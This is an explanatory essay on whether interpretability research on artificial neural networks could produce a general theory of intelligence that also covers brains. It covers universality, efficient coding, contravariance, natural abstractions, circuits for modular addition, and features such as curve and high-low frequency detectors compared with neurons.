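# Could understanding artificial neural networks yield a general theory of intelligence that also covers brains?

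## What is the hope, and what would count as a general theory of intelligence?

Interpretability is the study of what a trained artificial neural network computes internally, and how. Most people who work on it want to know what AI systems are doing, often for safety reasons. Some of them, along with a number of physicists and neuroscientists, also hope that the principles they find in artificial networks will hold for any intelligent system, including the human brain. The theorist Surya Ganguli wrote in Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) that general laws may govern how intelligent behaviour emerges from large networks of connected neurons, biological or artificial. That is narrower than "any intelligent system", since it excludes a chess program made of hand-written rules. In practice, a general theory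 of intelligence here means a theory of networks that learn.

### What an artificial network is

An artificial network consists of simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the unit's activation:

a = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is a constant offset and φ is the nonlinear function. A common choice of φ replaces every negative sum with zero. A stack of layers without φ could compute only what a single layer can, but a large enough network with φ can approximate almost any mapping from inputs to outputs.

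Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out random, and the designer picks a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. Training then repeats one step a very large number of times: work out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and nudge every weight in the direction that lowers it. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and η for the size of the nudge, the step is

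θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

This is gradient descent. Backpropagation is the usual method for computing the gradient ∇L, by passing errors backwards through the layers. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that a researcher can record every weight, activation and gradient in this procedure. But there may be billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell just by looking at them why the network labels a picture "dog".

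The design of artificial neural networks is loosely borrowed from the brain. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired AI, lists neurons as units of computation, synapses (the junctions between neurons) as adjustable parameters, nonlinear activation, and depth as the four borrowings. But a weight is one number, whereas a synapse in the hippocampus, a region that supports memory of recent events, contains a chemical network of hundreds of kinds of molecules. Ganguli describes this network as capable of sophisticated processing over time. Real neurons also mostly signal in brief electrical pulses called spikes, and they can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) adds that researchers still dispute whether the brain uses anything like backpropagation. Ganguli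 explains that a synapse can adjust itself only with information physically available to it, and it is not obvious that information about an error at the far end of the brain is available there.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's interpretability team before he moved to Anthropic, explained the motive in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. Networks can classify images and translate text, but nobody knows how to write a program that does those things directly, so he wanted to find out how the networks do them.

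Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. A representation is the pattern of activity by which a layer encodes an input. If the layer has 500 units, each photograph produces 500 activations, which can serve as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as the presence of a wheel. *Zoom In* claims that features correspond to directions in that space. A direction is sometimes a single unit and sometimes a weighted combination of several. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carry out a computation.

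One of the essay's examples is a unit that responds to cars. Window features excite it near the top of its patch of the image and wheel features excite it near the bottom, so a researcher can read "windows above wheels" off the weights. The researcher can also predict what will change after an edit to those weights, and check. Work that looks for parts and steps in this way is called mechanistic interpretability. Some units are harder to interpret. One in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which is one reason to think in terms of directions as well as single units.

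The essay's last claim, universality, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." The essay calls this claim speculative, along with its claims about features and circuits, and compares the three to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. Its evidence for universality, which it calls anecdotal, is that a couple of low-level visual features, including curve detectors, had appeared in several image networks with different designs and, in some cases, different training data. It also notes that a high correlation between units in two networks doesn't establish that they encode the same thing, since a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same photographs.

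If the claim holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it for each new model. If it is mostly false, they must start over with every model they care about. If artificial networks with different designs keep developing the same parts, brains might have them too. In the 2021 interview, Olah compared this recurrence to the similar anatomies of different animals and said it was "really tempting" to think the same things form in humans. He said "maybe" more than once, and his examples came from vision.

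By April 2026 the evidence that artificial networks resemble one another had grown considerably, and Simon and colleagues treat this similarity as one of five reasons to expect a theory of deep learning. They are much more careful about brains, describing the extent to which artificial networks match them as controversial. They also note that even the convergence among artificial networks depends heavily on the measure of similarity used.

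### Three different hopes

Someone who says that interpretability will help explain the brain may mean that its research tools will also work on brains, that particular findings will also hold there, or that one mathematical theory will cover both brains and artificial networks. In most disputes, people confuse these claims, usually by offering evidence for a weaker one in support of a stronger one.

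Tools already carry over between the study of brains and the study of artificial networks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives two examples that started in neuroscience. Representational similarity analysis, which compares systems by which inputs each one represents similarly, began in 2008 as a method for analyzing recordings of human brain activity. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, is essentially a technique that brain-imaging researchers already had. Methods also move in the other direction. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Brain-to-Speech Models Across Speech Modes* (2026) applies interpretability methods to networks trained on neural data.

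But a shared tool is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since a microscope works on both leaves and ball bearings. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that interpretability still lacks a general logic for getting from experimental results to claims about mechanism, and that neuroscience has repeatedly run into the same problem.

A bolder claim is that findings transfer between artificial networks and brains. Researchers can test this case by case, by finding a feature or coding scheme in one and looking for it in the other. Each success is limited to its own domain, so finding curve detectors in both is informative about early vision but not very informative about language or planning. Still, a long run of such successes would need an explanation.

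That explanation might be the single theory that covers both artificial networks and brains. Of the hopes, this one would matter most if it were borne out, but it has the least support. *From generative AI to the brain* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the principles behind generative AI also operate in the brain, and urges neuroscientists to check. Simon and colleagues write that the principles of learning in artificial networks "may also shed light" on biological intelligence. To fulfill this hope, someone would have to produce equations whose terms experimenters can measure in both artificial networks and brains.

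These claims rise in ambition, but a common theory doesn't require common parts. Helium and nitrogen consist of different particles, yet the same gas law describes both at ordinary pressures. Common parts also don't guarantee a common theory of the systems that contain them. A brain and a network might share a hundred visual features because both take in a world full of edges and faces, in which case the right theory would mostly be about the world. Simon and colleagues raise this possibility themselves, suggesting that the study of networks may in the end be a study of the structure of data. So finding shared features, or failing to find them, wouldn't settle whether a general theory exists.

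### Steam engines and aircraft

Simon and colleagues offer two precedents for expecting a theory of machines to extend to living things. Steam engines came before the science that explains them, and the effort to understand them helped motivate thermodynamics, which explains much more than engines. Aeroplanes were developed by trial and error, with some inspiration from nature. They helped motivate aerodynamic theory, which then improved aircraft and deepened our understanding of how birds fly. By this analogy, deep learning is still where steam engines were before thermodynamics, because it works but nobody can fully explain why.

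The precedents show that events can happen in this order. Aeroplanes don't look much like sparrows, but the same aerodynamics applies to both, so the fact that artificial networks look little like brains doesn't rule out learning about brains from them.

The successes of thermodynamics and aerodynamics don't establish that deep learning is a similar case, because two examples picked with hindsight don't show how often a useful technology leads to no general theory. A sparrow and an aeroplane obey the same physics because both fly through air, but it's unclear what brains and artificial networks share that would put them under one theory. It might be the structure of the world they both learn about, the statistics of very large numbers of simple units, or the learning process itself. Simon and colleagues focus mostly on the learning process, under the name "learning mechanics", but a theory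 of gradient descent may explain little about a brain that learns by some other rule. Thermodynamics and aerodynamics also had quantities like temperature and pressure, which can be measured in the same way in an engine and an animal, while intelligence has nothing comparable yet.

Ganguli took the bird comparison more slowly, and I find his version of it more useful than the slogan would be without it.

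Flight requires both thrust and lift. Birds get thrust by flapping and jets by burning fuel, but both get lift from a curved wing with higher air pressure below it than above. The same theory of lift therefore explains a gliding bird and an aeroplane, but knowing how a jet engine works doesn't help explain a wingbeat. If brains and networks follow this pattern, a common theory would cover some of what they do, and the rest would need separate accounts.

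### Marr's levels

The British neuroscientist David Marr argued in *Vision* (1982) that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of feathers. His point was that explanations have to come at the right level. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976), Marr described four nearly independent levels, but the version in general use has three, which he and colleagues illustrate with a cash register.

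| Level | Question | Cash register | What a brain and a network would share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | What problem does the system solve? | Addition | The same task |
| Algorithm | What steps and what encoding solve it? | Decimal digits, right to left, with carrying | The same method |
| Implementation | What physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or silicon | The same machinery |

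A theory that holds at one level can fail at another. A mechanical till and a phone both add, perhaps by the same steps, but share no physical parts. In object recognition, convolutional image networks have tended to rely on texture where people rely more on shape, so one can describe the two as solving the same problem by different algorithms. He and colleagues point out that one could just as well include texture in the description of the problem, in which case the two already differ at the top level. Marr's scheme won't settle this kind of disagreement, but it requires people to specify which similarity they are claiming.

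Much of the interesting disagreement is about the algorithm and how far biology dictates it. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, separate biological details that constrain the brain's choice of algorithm from those that merely implement whatever algorithm it runs. In a computer chip, for example, finite memory limits which programs can run, while the chemical treatment of the silicon is vital but doesn't limit them. They think surprisingly few biological details constrain the algorithm, chiefly that firing rates can't fall below zero and that energy is scarce. They would provisionally put spikes, dendrites (the branches on which a neuron receives its inputs) and glia (the brain's non-neuronal support cells) among the details that matter less.

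If they are right, most differences between units and neurons don't prevent a shared theory of algorithms. They concede that the thesis is "a long way from substantiated", and that researchers studying vision often don't know the algorithm or even the task. But Ganguli cites theoretical work in which the molecular complexity of a synapse may be essential to how much a network can remember.

Temporal-difference learning is an algorithm-level theory that already covers both animals and machines, which makes it a closer precedent than the steam engine. It improves predictions of future reward by using the error in earlier predictions. Experiments on animal conditioning inspired it, AI researchers made it a foundation of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and neuroscientists then used it to interpret dopamine neurons as carriers of that error signal. This is encouraging, but researchers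 devised the algorithm themselves rather than finding it inside a trained network through interpretability. It is also a theory only of learning from reward, not of intelligence as a whole.

### How to tell whether a theory has succeeded

The following chapters apply three tests to each candidate theory. The most important is that it should predict something about brains that nobody used to build it. Olah and colleagues proposed a version of this test in 2020, in which researchers would find a previously unknown feature in artificial networks and biologists would then find it in brains. They thought this would be extremely strong evidence for universality. The test is needed because large networks contain so many things that a researcher who already knows what a brain area does can search one until something in it looks similar.

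The prediction should also be numerical. "Both systems process information in stages" is so general that it also describes a post office, whereas a numerical prediction can be wrong by a measurable amount. Simon and colleagues require numerical predictions of their own theory. They also observe that mechanistic interpretability remains largely qualitative, so its findings will probably need some added mathematics to meet this standard.

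Finally, a general theory should come with a statement of where it stops applying. The ideal gas law works well until the gas condenses into a liquid, and *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) counts predicting such breakdowns among the best signs of success for a finer-grained science. A theory of brains and networks might hold only for certain brain areas, tasks, learning rules or numbers of units. An account that could fit any system, whatever it did, would have no such limits, and a neuroscientist could learn nothing about the brain from it.

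## Why might brains and artificial networks arrive at the same solutions?

If brains and artificial networks end up with the same features despite their differences, the reason may be that both learn from the same sort of data, that hard tasks have few solutions, or that the world divides into parts that any good predictor would pick out. Researchers have now expressed each of these ideas in equations, which makes its assumptions easier to see.

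### Efficient coding

In a photograph of a forest, unlike in random noise, neighbouring pixels tend to be about equally bright, and sudden changes in brightness usually occur along lines. Olshausen and Field (1996) point out in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that a system can encode images more efficiently by using such regularities.

The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that sensory neurons encode information so that each neuron's activity is as independent of the others' as possible. If two neurons always fire together, the second is redundant. Barlow expressed this idea in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how hard a variable is to predict. When neurons duplicate one another's information, their individual entropies add up to more than the entropy of the whole group. A code that lowers the individual entropies while keeping all the information about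 the image therefore removes duplication.

This doesn't yet predict any particular feature. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell, got a prediction by adding the conjecture that any natural image consists of a few elements from a large stock. A good code would then be sparse, with most neurons nearly silent for any given image. A neuron that is nearly always silent is easy to predict, so its entropy is low.

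Their model treats a patch of an image, I, as a weighted sum of elements φᵢ, each of which is a small pattern of light and dark:

I(x,y) = Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)

The weight aᵢ stands for a neuron's activity and changes with every image, while the elements change only slowly, as the system learns. Learning minimises

E = Σₓᵧ [I(x,y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x,y)]² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the gap between the real patch and the patch rebuilt from the elements. The second term penalizes activity, where σ is a scaling constant and λ sets the weight given to sparseness relative to accuracy. The absolute value is one function that works for S. Suppose one description of a patch uses a single element at strength 1 and another uses two elements at about 0.7 each, so that both have the same total squared activity. With σ set to 1, the penalties are 1 and about 1.4, so the penalty favors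 the description with one active element.

An edge has one location and one direction, so a single element shaped like a short edge, in the right place and at the right angle, can account for it with one large weight. Broad wave patterns can reproduce the same edge, but only if many of them add up there and cancel everywhere else, and each one adds a penalty. Principal components analysis, an older method that considers only correlations between pairs of pixels, produces broad patterns, most of which look nothing like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex prefer. It produces nearly the same patterns when the images' wave components are randomly shifted, which destroys the edges.

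Olshausen and Field trained 192 elements, starting from random patterns, on patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest. After about 400,000 presentations, the vast majority of the elements had become small oriented stripes. These resembled the patterns preferred by simple cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to an edge or bar at a particular place and angle. The match was good but not exact, since the learned patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 times for real simple cells.

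Their control experiments matter more to the question of transfer than this match does. The same algorithm learned single pixels from artificial images of scattered bright pixels, and it learned gratings from images of a few overlaid gratings. So the edges came from the photographs and weren't built into the method.

Olah and colleagues call it widely accepted that the first layer of an image network trained on natural images also learns local striped patterns of much the same kind, called Gabor filters. Most of these networks are trained to label photographs rather than reconstruct them, and they learn the filters without any penalty on their activity. If quite different objectives lead to the same features, the images probably explain most of the agreement. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to find the same early visual features in brains, but it also means that we can infer little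 from these filters about what the brain is optimising.

Biology suggests that the input influences only some features of a visual system. *Natural Abstractions* (Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, 2023) quotes a survey by Jan Kirchner that lists neurons tuned to particular orientations in fruit flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques. Pinwheels, in which cells with different preferred angles surround a common point on the cortex, occur in only some animals. Olshausen and Field also acknowledged that their model left out other properties of simple cells, such as a preference for one direction of motion, and the more nonlinear neurons at later stages of vision.

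### Contravariance

The demands of the task may shape a unit that detects dogs' heads as much as the statistics of the images do. Many different networks could tell a circle from a square on a grey background, but presumably far fewer could sort real photographs into a thousand categories. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins call this the contravariance principle: harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other.

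Part of this argument is true by definition. If "task A is harder than task B" means that everything that can do A can also do B, then A can't have more solutions than B. The substantive claim is that the tasks brains face are hard enough that the remaining solutions work in similar ways internally. That doesn't follow from the definition, because a smaller set of solutions can still be varied, just as half of a mixed crowd can be as mixed as the whole.

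In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn the principle into theorems. They distinguish weak from strong alignment. Two layers are weakly aligned if some linear map, plus a constant offset, converts the activations of one into those of the other. The layers are strongly aligned if their individual units pair off, so that, for example, unit 12 in one network behaves like unit 40 in the other, up to a scale factor. Weak alignment looks much easier to achieve. Rotating all of a layer's activations by 45 degrees leaves them weakly aligned with the originals, although the units no longer match.

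The nonlinear step between layers removes much of this freedom. Replacing negative numbers with zero creates a fold in a unit's response along the line where its input is zero. A rotated network has folds along different lines, and no linear map can move a fold. So if two networks match linearly both before and after the nonlinear step, their folds must coincide, which means their units must match too.

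This applies only to units that the task really uses. Some inputs must fall on each side of the unit's fold, and the next layer must give its output a nonzero weight. Yamins and Nayebi therefore measure the difficulty of a task at a given layer by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network can bring its loss below a set level. If the layer has d units, at least m/d of them must match:

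share of matched units ≥ m/d

In a layer of 100 units, a task guarantees an 80% match if it forces the layer to use 80 of them, but almost no match if it forces the layer to use only 5.

This doesn't explain why two networks would match linearly in the first place. The next theorem concerns minimal networks, which roughly means that no unit in a layer is redundant. If two such networks match linearly at the final layer, they also match at the layer before it, and at the one before that, except in a set of cases with probability zero. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering, and because of it they describe convergence between brains and artificial networks as probably inevitable.

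The theorems don't yet justify so much confidence. Real networks never agree exactly, and the version of the theorem that tolerates error allows it to grow by some factor at each layer from the output back towards the input. If that factor were 2, five layers would multiply the squared error by about a thousand, and the guarantee could easily become meaningless. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the factor for any standard architecture. They also assume that training doesn't steer networks towards the exceptional cases, and that the networks' outputs agree. Two networks can label every photograph correctly while giving quite different scores to the wrong labels. The paper is a recent preprint, and Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT with key steps in the zippering proofs, which they verified themselves.

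Experimental evidence supports the more modest idea that constraints make solutions more similar. Yamins and Nayebi cite an experiment by Ann Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another. On harder tasks, separately trained networks had more similar patterns of activity over time, even though their weights differed more.

*Contravariance Theory* treats difficulty as mostly a property of the task, but *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) shows that the size of a network's output weights can matter as much. With small output weights, a recurrent network can produce the right output only through its strongest patterns of activity, and networks trained separately on the same task became much alike. With large output weights, a weak pattern is enough to drive the output, which leaves the rest of the activity free to vary, and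 networks trained on the same tasks differed more. A comparison with the brain therefore needs to consider both how difficult the task is and how tightly the behaviour constrains the activity that produces it, which may differ between the brain and the artificial network.

### Natural abstractions

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, defends a broader claim that would also cover systems with different goals. His natural abstraction hypothesis starts from the observation that most details of a physical system make no difference far away from it. In an example from Jenner and colleagues, a mouse running from a cat doesn't need to know how each of the cat's hairs moves, because the effects of those movements fade before they reach the mouse. The cat's position and direction do matter to the mouse, and would matter to almost anything else near the cat. Wentworth proposes in *Natural Abstraction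 Hypothesis* that most human concepts are compact summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, make part of this precise. A latent is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly. Take two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

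- **Mediation:** once the latent is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the latent accounts for everything they have in common.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium approximately meets both. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk provide almost no information about a distant one. The bias of a die works the same way if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ is the next 500.

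Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, and Bob's latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. A natural latent can be worked out from either variable alone, so it is information that X₁ and X₂ share. Bob's latent captures all the information they share, including Alice's latent. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete copy of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, so Alice's latent has to be recoverable from each.

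The results still hold approximately when their conditions are only approximately met. In a worked example with a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips, the bias determines the median of a batch to within about 0.12 bits.

The theorem is about information, though, so it doesn't establish the hypothesis, which is about concepts. Suppose Bob's latent is a complete copy of X₁, in this case the position and speed of every molecule in one chunk of gas. Anyone could calculate the temperature from that record, but nothing in it corresponds to temperature in particular. Similarly, the retina's activity contains the information that a cat is present, but nobody would say the retina has a cat detector. Alice can therefore translate her concept into Bob's terms even if Bob doesn't have the concept. An interpretability researcher looking for a direction that encodes the concept needs more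 than the possibility of such a translation.

Wentworth and Lorell's intuition for getting from translation to convergence is that a system with limited bandwidth should tend to use the natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that mediates between the observations. This is plausible, but they say convergence wasn't the paper's main focus. Natural latents also don't exist for every pair of observations, so it's an empirical question whether "dog" or "promise" corresponds to one.

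Earlier attempts to extend the mathematics have had mixed results. Jenner and colleagues formally proved one of Wentworth's early results, on how information survives along a chain of variables. But Wentworth told them that another proof, meant to show that the relevant probability distributions take a convenient form, was wrong, and that he thought the claim itself was 80% likely to be false. Jenner and colleagues also caution that agreement among humans is weak evidence about minds in general, since human minds resemble each other anyway.

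### One sum, several algorithms

The examples of curve detectors and temperatures are suggestive, but a stricter test would be to train several networks on the same task, work out the whole algorithm each one uses, and compare them. Researchers have come closest to this with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 7 + 9 is 4, because nine hours after seven o'clock is four o'clock.

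A network can solve this with angles. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 becomes 210 degrees and 9 becomes 270 degrees. They add up to 480 degrees, which is one full turn plus 120 degrees, and 120 degrees is 4 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues, who reverse-engineered a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) in 2023, found that it did modular addition by trigonometry of this kind. Nobody had programmed the trigonometry in. The network stores each number as a cosine and a sine, so to add two angles it has to multiply:

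cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

Trained networks usually contain several such circuits, each with its own frequency. At frequency 5, for example, the step from one number to the next is 150 degrees instead of 30.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) describes a different algorithm, which Ziqian Zhong and colleagues identified in "The Clock and the Pizza" (2023). The pizza algorithm places the numbers on the same circle but adds the two points as vectors, which takes no multiplication. The sum of the vectors for 210 and 270 degrees points halfway between them, at 240 degrees, which later layers have to turn into the answer 4. They also have to turn 60 degrees into 4, because the sum of the vectors for 1 and 3 points there. If two numbers are directly opposite each other on the circle, their vectors cancel and the sum has no direction, a problem the clock algorithm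 doesn't have.

So there are at least two ways to do even a sum as simple as modular addition. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues studied the composition of elements of mathematical groups, a broader family of tasks that includes modular addition. According to Jenner and colleagues, Chughtai's team found that networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same order of training data.

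Two years later, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argued that the clock and pizza methods are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. For example, it can be used to add 7 and 9 modulo 12. The two numbers leave remainders of 1 and 0 when divided by 3, so their sum leaves 1. They leave 3 and 1 when divided by 4, and these add up to 4, so their sum leaves 0. The only number from 0 to 11 with those two remainders is 4, which is what 16 leaves when divided by 12.

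The networks do something similar with spacings that don't divide the modulus evenly. In a pizza network that added modulo 59, one cluster of neurons had a frequency of 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.93, a neuron in this cluster that responded strongly to a number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each cluster narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and the sets from clusters with different spacings overlap at the correct answer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports the same pattern in a clock network.

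Whether these networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail "algorithm" includes. The two circuits take different steps, so someone who edited the weights of one as if it were the other would get the wrong result. At a coarser level, both combine overlapping sets of candidates. That description is still informative, because a network that had memorised a table of answers would also get the sums right but needn't show regular spacing. This suggests that the descriptions most likely to carry over to brains may be more abstract than the circuits researchers usually draw.

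Recurrent networks also vary in the solutions they reach, and no unifying account of this variation exists yet. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted 400 networks trained on one task into solution types, partly by how they extrapolated beyond their training. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained on the same task with the same loss function developed several internal structures, although the group of units that produced one of the rhythms stayed largely separate from the rest across training runs. The paper compares this variety with degeneracy in biological circuits, where structurally different systems perform the same function. Philosophers call the general possibility multiple realizability. If animals of a single species can differ in this way, it would be odd to expect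 one artificial network to match them all in detail.

### Do brains and current models meet the conditions?

| Argument | Data | Task | Limits on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient coding | Inputs with the same statistics | Preserve information about the input | Activity has a cost |
| Contravariance | The same range of inputs | The same hard task, with matching outputs | Few or no redundant units |
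| Natural abstraction | Shared observations that have a natural latent | Predict some parts of the world from others | Too little bandwidth to keep everything |

The condition that brains and networks receive similar data holds best for early vision. Photographs and the light that reaches an eye have many of the same edges and textures, even though an animal sees a moving scene and chooses where to look. Similarity is much harder to claim for a language model trained on text. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge because the data reflect the same reality. If that were true, the data would not need to be as similar.

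The condition on the task is harder to meet. An image classifier chooses among labels, whereas a monkey uses its eyes to climb, find food and recognise its relatives. The monkey's harder task constrains its brain but not the model, which only has to solve its own, easier task. That easier task may have many solutions that look nothing like a monkey's brain. Contravariance therefore applies only if the part of the task that both systems share is hard.

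All three arguments also depend on some kind of scarcity. Brains plausibly meet this condition, since Whittington and Dorrell think energy is one of the few biological details that constrain the brain's algorithms. Yamins and Nayebi likewise speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy, but nobody has measured how close to minimal a brain is. Large artificial networks look far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the relevant measure is the share of units in a layer that the task requires, not the total number of weights, and that larger language models keep improving, so the extra capacity must be useful. This evidence is indirect at best, since a network can benefit from more units on average even if many are redundant. Yamins and Nayebi suggest direct tests, such as removing units or retraining the network with narrower layers to see how far it can shrink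 before its performance suffers.

They advise neuroscientists to study hard, natural tasks, because easy ones have too many solutions. Modular addition is an easy task, so the variety of circuits found there is only weak evidence against contravariance. But interpretability researchers have come closest to working out a complete algorithm on small tasks like this one. If contravariance is right, the algorithms they understand best are among the least likely to be found in a brain.

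## Have features found in artificial networks turned up in brains?

If similar data and hard tasks push brains and artificial networks towards the same solutions, some of the same features should appear in both. Several seem to, but a match is stronger evidence if the feature was found in the network first, because someone who searches a large network for something resembling a known kind of brain cell will probably find it.

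Most of the well-known matches were found in brains first. For example, neuroscientists described simple cells, which act as edge filters, decades before anyone trained a deep image network.

### Curve detectors

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. In InceptionV1, each detector responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together the detectors cover all orientations.

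The evidence that these units detect curves is unusually thorough. Images optimised to excite one of the units showed curves, as did the photographs that excited it most. The units also responded to artificial curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one unit gradually stopped responding while the next one in the family became active. The researchers could also work out from the weights how the network detects curves, which is by combining shorter curves into a longer one. The units that take input from the curve detectors detect shapes that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. The researchers also built a replacement circuit, setting all its weights by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

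Neuroscientists can do only some of this with a brain. Visual neuroscientists routinely test cells with photographs and artificial shapes, and Olah and colleagues borrowed those methods from them. But nobody can set the weights of a living cortex by hand. The evidence for curve detectors in brains therefore comes mostly from what the cells respond to, and it doesn't show whether the cortex builds them the way artificial networks do.

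In 1999, Anitha Pasupathy and Charles Connor reported that many neurons in V4, a mid-level visual area in macaques, respond most strongly to angles and curves that point in a particular direction. These neurons resemble InceptionV1's curve detectors, but may not detect the same feature, since the detectors in InceptionV1 respond much less to sharp corners.

### Concepts and memories

A more surprising resemblance involves CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with their captions. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah described a neuron in CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and an image of his written name. Another responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "lemon" and "banana". He compared these multimodal neurons to the "Halle Berry neuron", which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues reported in 2005. Using electrodes implanted in the medial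 temporal lobe of epilepsy patients, a region involved in memory, they found a neuron that responded to photographs of the actress, drawings of her and her written name.

Neurons in patients and units in CLIP were tested differently. An electrode in a patient records whichever neurons are nearby, and the patient has time to look at only a limited set of pictures. A neuron that responds only to Halle Berry in that set might also respond to many things the patient never saw. Researchers studying CLIP can choose any unit, test it on a huge number of images and optimise new ones to activate it. This often reveals a broader meaning than a few pictures would suggest. One unit that Olah described responds to alarm clocks, early times of day and pancakes, and seems to represent "morning".

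CLIP's training data could also explain the resemblance. People wrote the captions, and people call a picture of Spider-Man "Spider-Man", so a model can match pictures with captions better if it represents the face and the name together. CLIP is therefore a poor test of whether a system trained without human captions would form the same concepts.

The comparison between induction heads and human memory is more abstract. An induction head is a circuit in a language model that continues a repeated sequence. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text and the model now reads "Harry", the induction head finds what followed the earlier "Harry" and makes "Potter" more likely. In *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024), Li Ji-An and colleagues compared these circuits with the contextual maintenance and retrieval model, which psychologists use to explain how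 people recall lists of words. After recalling one word, people tend to recall another that was near it in the list, most often the word that followed it. In the psychologists' model, this happens because recalling a word also brings back the context in which it appeared. Ji-An and colleagues found that some parts of language models had a similar bias, and that removing those parts made the models worse at learning from the text they were given.

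This result matches a network to a theory of human behaviour. No one recorded an induction head in a hippocampus, and other mechanisms could produce the same order of recall. The result is interesting as a claim about algorithms, in Marr's sense, but is weaker evidence about the brain than a comparison with neurons.

### High-low frequency detectors

High-low frequency detectors are a better test because researchers found them in networks first. Each detector responds when one side of its patch of the image contains fine detail and the other only gradual changes, as at the edge of someone's hair in a portrait with a blurred background. Olah and colleagues hadn't expected these detectors and were confused by them at first. They came to think that the network uses them to find the boundaries of objects, especially when the background is out of focus. They showed examples from four networks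 with different designs, and mentioned that some neuroscientists had suggested that biologists might find this feature in brains.

Six years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They wanted to know how much an image can change while a given neuron keeps responding strongly to it, and had not designed the experiment to look for high-low frequency detectors.

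On the first day, the researchers showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording from thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex. Overnight, they trained an artificial network to predict how each neuron would respond to any image. On photographs the network hadn't seen, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.71 after a correction for noise, across 33,714 neurons in 14 mice. They then used the network to search for 20 images for each neuron that differed from one another as much as possible, while each still produced at least 85% of the neuron's strongest predicted response. On the second day, they showed the mice these images and recorded from the same neurons.

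A simple cell should yield 20 nearly identical images. A complex cell, which responds to stripes at a particular angle wherever the light and dark bands fall, should yield the same stripes shifted by different amounts. But for many of the mouse neurons, one part of the image stayed the same across all 20, while the other part looked like different patches of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

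Recordings from 500 neurons in eight mice supported this. The varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the favourite image, not far below the predicted 85%. The researchers also made images with a fixed pattern on one side and a random piece of a texture on the other. These produced responses 86% as strong as the original varied images did. When the random texture filled the neuron's whole patch, responses were only 31% as strong.

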